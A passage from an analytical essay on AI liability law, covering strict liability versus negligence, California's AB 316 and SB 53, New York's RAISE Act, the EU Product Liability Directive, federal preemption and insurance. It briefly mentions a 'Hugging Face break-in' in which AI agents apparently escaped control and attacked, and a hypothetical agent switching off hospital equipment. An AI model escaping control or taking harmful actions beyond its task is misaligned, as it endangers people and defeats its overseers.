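Weil would also make developers strictly liable, arguing that courts ask the wrong question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil thinks a court would likewise ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.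 No court has yet had to decide whether releasing an AI model can be negligent for the same reason. If other courts would hold that it can, Weil's main objection to negligence is much weaker.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would penalise developers for making useful models. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet, a general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft. The developer's safest response would be to make the model worse at teaching programming. Weil would rather have the government subsidise beneficial AI than excuse developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still lose money on each risky answer and so would still refuse to give it. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026)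 also opposes strict liability for every AI harm, though it grants that a neural network can seem too opaque for anyone to prove it defective.

Strict liability could instead apply only to extreme dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, describes mass casualties from frontier AI as the kind of risk that the law "has always treated as abnormally dangerous". That is true of blasting, but courts rarely apply the rule to sellers, so it is mostly untrue for a company whose customer does the damage. Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around the dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is presumably over the line, but a model that finds flaws in complicated code is much harder to classify, because defenders need that ability too.

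The Hugging Face break-in is close to what Weil means by a near miss, since the damage was modest but the loss of control could have been much worse. Unlike Weil's approach, California's suit seeks penalties based on how many violations OpenAI committed rather than on what its agents might have done. Weil accepts that courts could take too long to establish strict liability and near-miss damages case by case, and wants legislatures to write both into law before such cases arise.

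## How statutes, restatements and contracts can change the rule

Weil wants legislatures to act before the first catastrophe. California's legislature has already settled one small part of the attribution question by banning the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban took effect on 1 January 2026, before any court had tested that defence. Poor court rulings would matter much less if legislators always acted this early, but they often don't, and statutes can also entrench mistakes.

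### What AB 316 rules out

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the rule, usually called AB 316 after the bill that created it. The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it doesn't settle whether the developer, deployer or user is liable. It bars only the defense that no legal person acted, and it gives victims no new claim.

Defendants keep their other defences, including that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to cut its electricity bill, and the agent switches off equipment that patients need. The developer can't escape liability by blaming the agent, but it can argue that the hospital ignored a warning to keep the agent away from medical equipment, or that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Judges will have to decide how to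 separate this last argument from the forbidden one, because evidence that an agent acted on its own is often also evidence that its behaviour was hard to predict.

According to a California legislative analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the technology industry group TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability by cutting off arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The final text mostly resolves this concern by expressly preserving evidence on foreseeability and on other people's fault.

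The analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to use it. Both could be right if companies had raised the defence but no court had ruled on it. Supporters of the bill didn't want to wait for a ruling. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego told legislators that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace, and that the median California appeal takes about a year and a half.

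In this case a statute came before any ruling, contrary to the lock-in hypothesis. But the choice was easy for legislators, and the state Assembly passed the bill 70 to 1. Deciding whether developers or users should be liable would be much more contentious.

### Duties on the largest developers

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on the same day. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

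Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three dangers:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
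- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators clearly had undirected agents in mind, but SB 53 doesn't settle who must compensate the victims of one.

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely copied California's law, including its lower threshold for casualties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

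Neither statute lets an injured person sue simply because a developer broke it. In California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. But a breach could help a victim who sues for negligence. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury, and the breach caused the injury. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it took reasonable steps to comply.

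Victims would have the most difficulty proving causation, because a developer's failure to publish a report would not itself cause a ventilator to shut off. The duty to follow the published framework is more useful to them. If a developer had promised continuous monitoring and never set it up, patients could argue that monitoring would have caught the agent in time. California makes a similar allegation in its suit against OpenAI.

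### Europe's revised product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, so European courts will have less need to debate whether AI is one. Each member state has to pass laws to implement the directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury, or damage to private property or data. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside another company's app.

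Under the directive, the manufacturer also owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's act contributed to the harm, though it can try to recover some of that amount from the third party. The 6,000 patients in the earlier worm example could therefore recover the penniless attacker's share from the manufacturer, which they could not do in some American states. They would have to show that the model was defective.

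Proving a defect should be easier in Europe than in many American states. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it.

The directive still leaves large gaps. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It probably also wouldn't cover an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, because a model that escapes during internal testing has not reached the market.

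A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. It aimed to help victims prove fault, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI, and outcomes can differ between countries.

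### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace much of this state law with a single statute, because federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order alone could not repeal any state law.

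The White House then released a policy framework in March 2026. *AI Liability Framework*, an online tracker, says the framework is non-binding and recommends federal standards in seven areas, including when federal law should override state law. The tracker also reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that month to put the December order into statute.

One of the framework's recommendations would answer part of the attribution question by stopping states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress adopted this and courts read "penalise" to include damages, the 6,000 patients could lose their case regardless of what their state's courts had said about negligence. The recommendation would do little to help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because no third party told its agents to attack.

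A narrower federal law that overrode only statutes written specifically for AI could have the opposite effect on early rulings. It would override AB 316 and SB 53 but leave negligence law in place, because negligence law applies to everyone. Courts would then have more power over AI liability than they do now, and state legislatures would be less able to correct their rulings.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would by contrast expand liability by letting people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law.

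### How a text that binds no court can spread a rule

A restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, but courts often do. The American Law Institute published a rule of strict product liability in 1965, when few courts had accepted one, and most states adopted it over the next two decades. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says people often treat a restatement almost like a statute. The 1998 restatement moved claims over defective designs away from strict liability and towards negligence without any legislature voting on the change.

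Some courts adopt restatement sections that are still in draft. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2025), a newsletter, reports that Hawaii's Supreme Court adopted a draft section on remedies.

The American Law Institute's AI project could spread a rule in the same way, although it isn't a restatement. Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor who leads the project, explains in the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that there is too little case law on AI to restate. The institute is therefore writing "principles", which are mainly for legislatures, agencies and companies but can also guide courts in a new field. According to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Geistfeld, the project aims to find "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology,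 would require".

This makes the project less likely than a restatement to copy the first AI rulings, but it could still give some of them more influence. If the final text used the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to illustrate how a chatbot can be a product, judges who had never read the order would see its reasoning in a respected reference work. A judge might then cite the institute rather than the Florida trial court, and readers would no longer see how weak the original authority was.

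A restatement can also spread an error. An article on the American Law Institute's blog argues that the 1998 restatement relied on a common assumption about the purpose of the 1965 rule, and so effectively dropped a test based on what consumers expect. That test could help someone injured by an AI system that malfunctions despite being built as designed.

The American Law Institute is unlikely to finish its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* before courts have to decide important cases. The institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026, and Ballard Spahr expects courts to face these issues long before the final volume appears, though preliminary drafts are already influencing legal discussion. Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld are leading the project. The listed participants include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, lawyers who represent injured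 people, and several sitting judges, including Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the social media addiction trial.

Such a broad group may notice problems that the parties to one lawsuit would miss, but voters elected few of its members. ATRA's *American Law Institute*, a critique from a business-backed group that campaigns against expansive liability, argues that recent restatements propose new rules instead of summarising existing ones. This objection is weaker against a project that openly aims to adapt the law, provided judges remember that aim when they rely on it.

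### Contracts, insurance and strangers

Companies also write their contracts around the rule they expect courts to apply. Suppose several courts hold that a business that uses an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does. AI companies would then write terms that make business customers reimburse them for any claims, and the customers would buy insurance against that cost. If a later court wanted to hold developers responsible, developers would argue that the change would upset arrangements across the whole economy. This kind of reliance is a plausible but not overwhelming cause of lock-in. Businesses renew most insurance policies every year, and courts abandoned the privity rule even though businesses had relied on it.

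Contracts can also weaken the effect of a ruling. If a court makes the developer pay an injured patient, and the hospital has promised to reimburse the developer, the hospital bears the cost in the end. The ruling still matters to the patient, because the developer has to pay even if the hospital is bankrupt.

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A small deployer whose policy has such a clause may be unable to pay a large judgment, which gives victims more reason to sue the developer. The exclusions suggest that insurers find the risk hard to price, and are weaker evidence that insurers are relying on a settled rule. Another article on the American Law Institute's blog argues that strict liability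 for AI would make compensation through insurance substantially more expensive, a cost that supporters of strict liability tend to ignore.

A verdict may lead companies to change their contracts even if it doesn't bind them. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *The Trouble with Cases*, discuss the famous verdict against McDonald's over a customer's burns from hot coffee. Other restaurants heard about that case but not about the lawsuits that failed or the billions of drinks that hurt no one, so they were likely to overestimate their own risk. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that restaurants across America began serving cooler coffee. A large verdict over a chatbot could similarly lead AI companies to change their terms long before an appeals court considers it.

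Ball proposes handling most AI risks through contracts. AI systems would negotiate terms between an AI company and each business customer, based on estimates of how risky the customer's plans are. The company might promise a florist generous compensation if something went wrong and offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about how they trained and tested their models. In return, companies that took part would get a shield from tort claims.

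This could work well for a business that can read the terms and go elsewhere, but it's much less suitable for strangers. A commenter on Ball's essay objects that the central problem is a careless developer injuring someone it has no contract with. The commenter adds that the terms a stranger would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract. If the shield removes their right to sue, they have little to bargain with.

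Ball does suggest that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But neither company negotiating a contract has much reason to compensate them, so legislators would have to require it. Otherwise the system would bring back something like the rule in *Winterbottom v. Wright*, the mail coach case.

### Who entrenches mistakes?

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators are the main danger. In Dickinson's account, they respond to public fear of a new technology by writing detailed rules before anyone knows how people will use it. The technology then changes, but the rules are hard to repeal. Dickinson would leave most AI disputes to the general law of negligence, fraud and contracts, because judges can apply that law to new facts without rewriting it.

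The best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity. Congress wrote it in 1986 with sophisticated criminals in mind and extended it ten years later to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once every office had computers, the statute could plausibly be read to make it an offence for an employee to check personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it decided *Van Buren v. United States* by six votes to three. The 1986 statute now also determines who acted when an AI agent shops online, which is the kind of mismatch Dickinson describes. In both cases, however, judges limited the damage without new legislation.

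Dickinson's history of elevators is less convincing. Courts mostly applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevators, while legislators produced oddities such as a Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But one of Dickinson's footnotes cites an 1895 Wisconsin case in which an injured person lost a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract. The court was applying the mail coach rule 53 years later, so general law made by judges had entrenched a mistake too.

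More recent cases support Dickinson better. In 2013 a federal judge in California let sudden-acceleration lawsuits against Toyota proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify the exact software fault. Courts could treat an opaque AI model the same way without a new statute.

Dickinson's criticism applies more to SB 53 than to AB 316. AB 316 contains almost no technical detail that could go out of date, so it's hard to see what it would lock in, though Dickinson might call it unnecessary. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model might need fewer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If the threshold became obsolete, some developers would escape the reporting duties but would still be subject to negligence law. A mistaken federal statute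 that shielded developers from negligence claims would be far more dangerous, because it would leave nothing to fall back on.

Dickinson also wants the law to permit innovation by default and respond once harm occurs. That is reasonable when the harm comes from a false statement or a misleading advertisement and courts can compensate the victim, but it is a poor approach to an accident that could kill thousands of people and bankrupt the company responsible.

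Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that either institution is reliably better. They find that legislatures, like judges, treat striking cases as typical, and often name laws after the victims of notorious crimes. The Brady Law on gun control, for example, is named after the press secretary shot in an attempt to kill President Reagan, although most gun crime is very different. But every lawsuit involves particular people and events, while a legislature can choose to study the whole problem before it acts.

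California's legislature came fairly close to doing that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. No AI catastrophe dominated the debate, but one probably will dominate the debate over any law that legislators write after it. If rogue agents shut down a power grid, the resulting statute might regulate agents on power grids in great detail and do nothing about models that help terrorists make weapons. By Schauer and Zeckhauser's reasoning, legislators are more likely to write a good general rule before a disaster than just after it.

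Ball would treat catastrophic risk separately, because managers tend to ignore extreme losses and neither contracts nor lawsuits do much to change that. Ball suggests, among other things, collective insurance like the American nuclear industry's. Congress created that system in 1957, before any commercial reactor in the country had had a serious accident. Each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and all operators must pay into a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's policy covers. The money also covers claims against the operator's suppliers, so victims have less need to prove which company was at fault. In exchange, Congress capped the industry's total liability, and victims of an accident that exceeded the cap would have to ask Congress for more.

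This statute covers a single technology and has lasted almost 70 years, which is hard to reconcile with Dickinson's general rule. It also settles much of the attribution question in advance. California and New York have created nothing similar for AI. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, and none of that money goes to victims under the statute.
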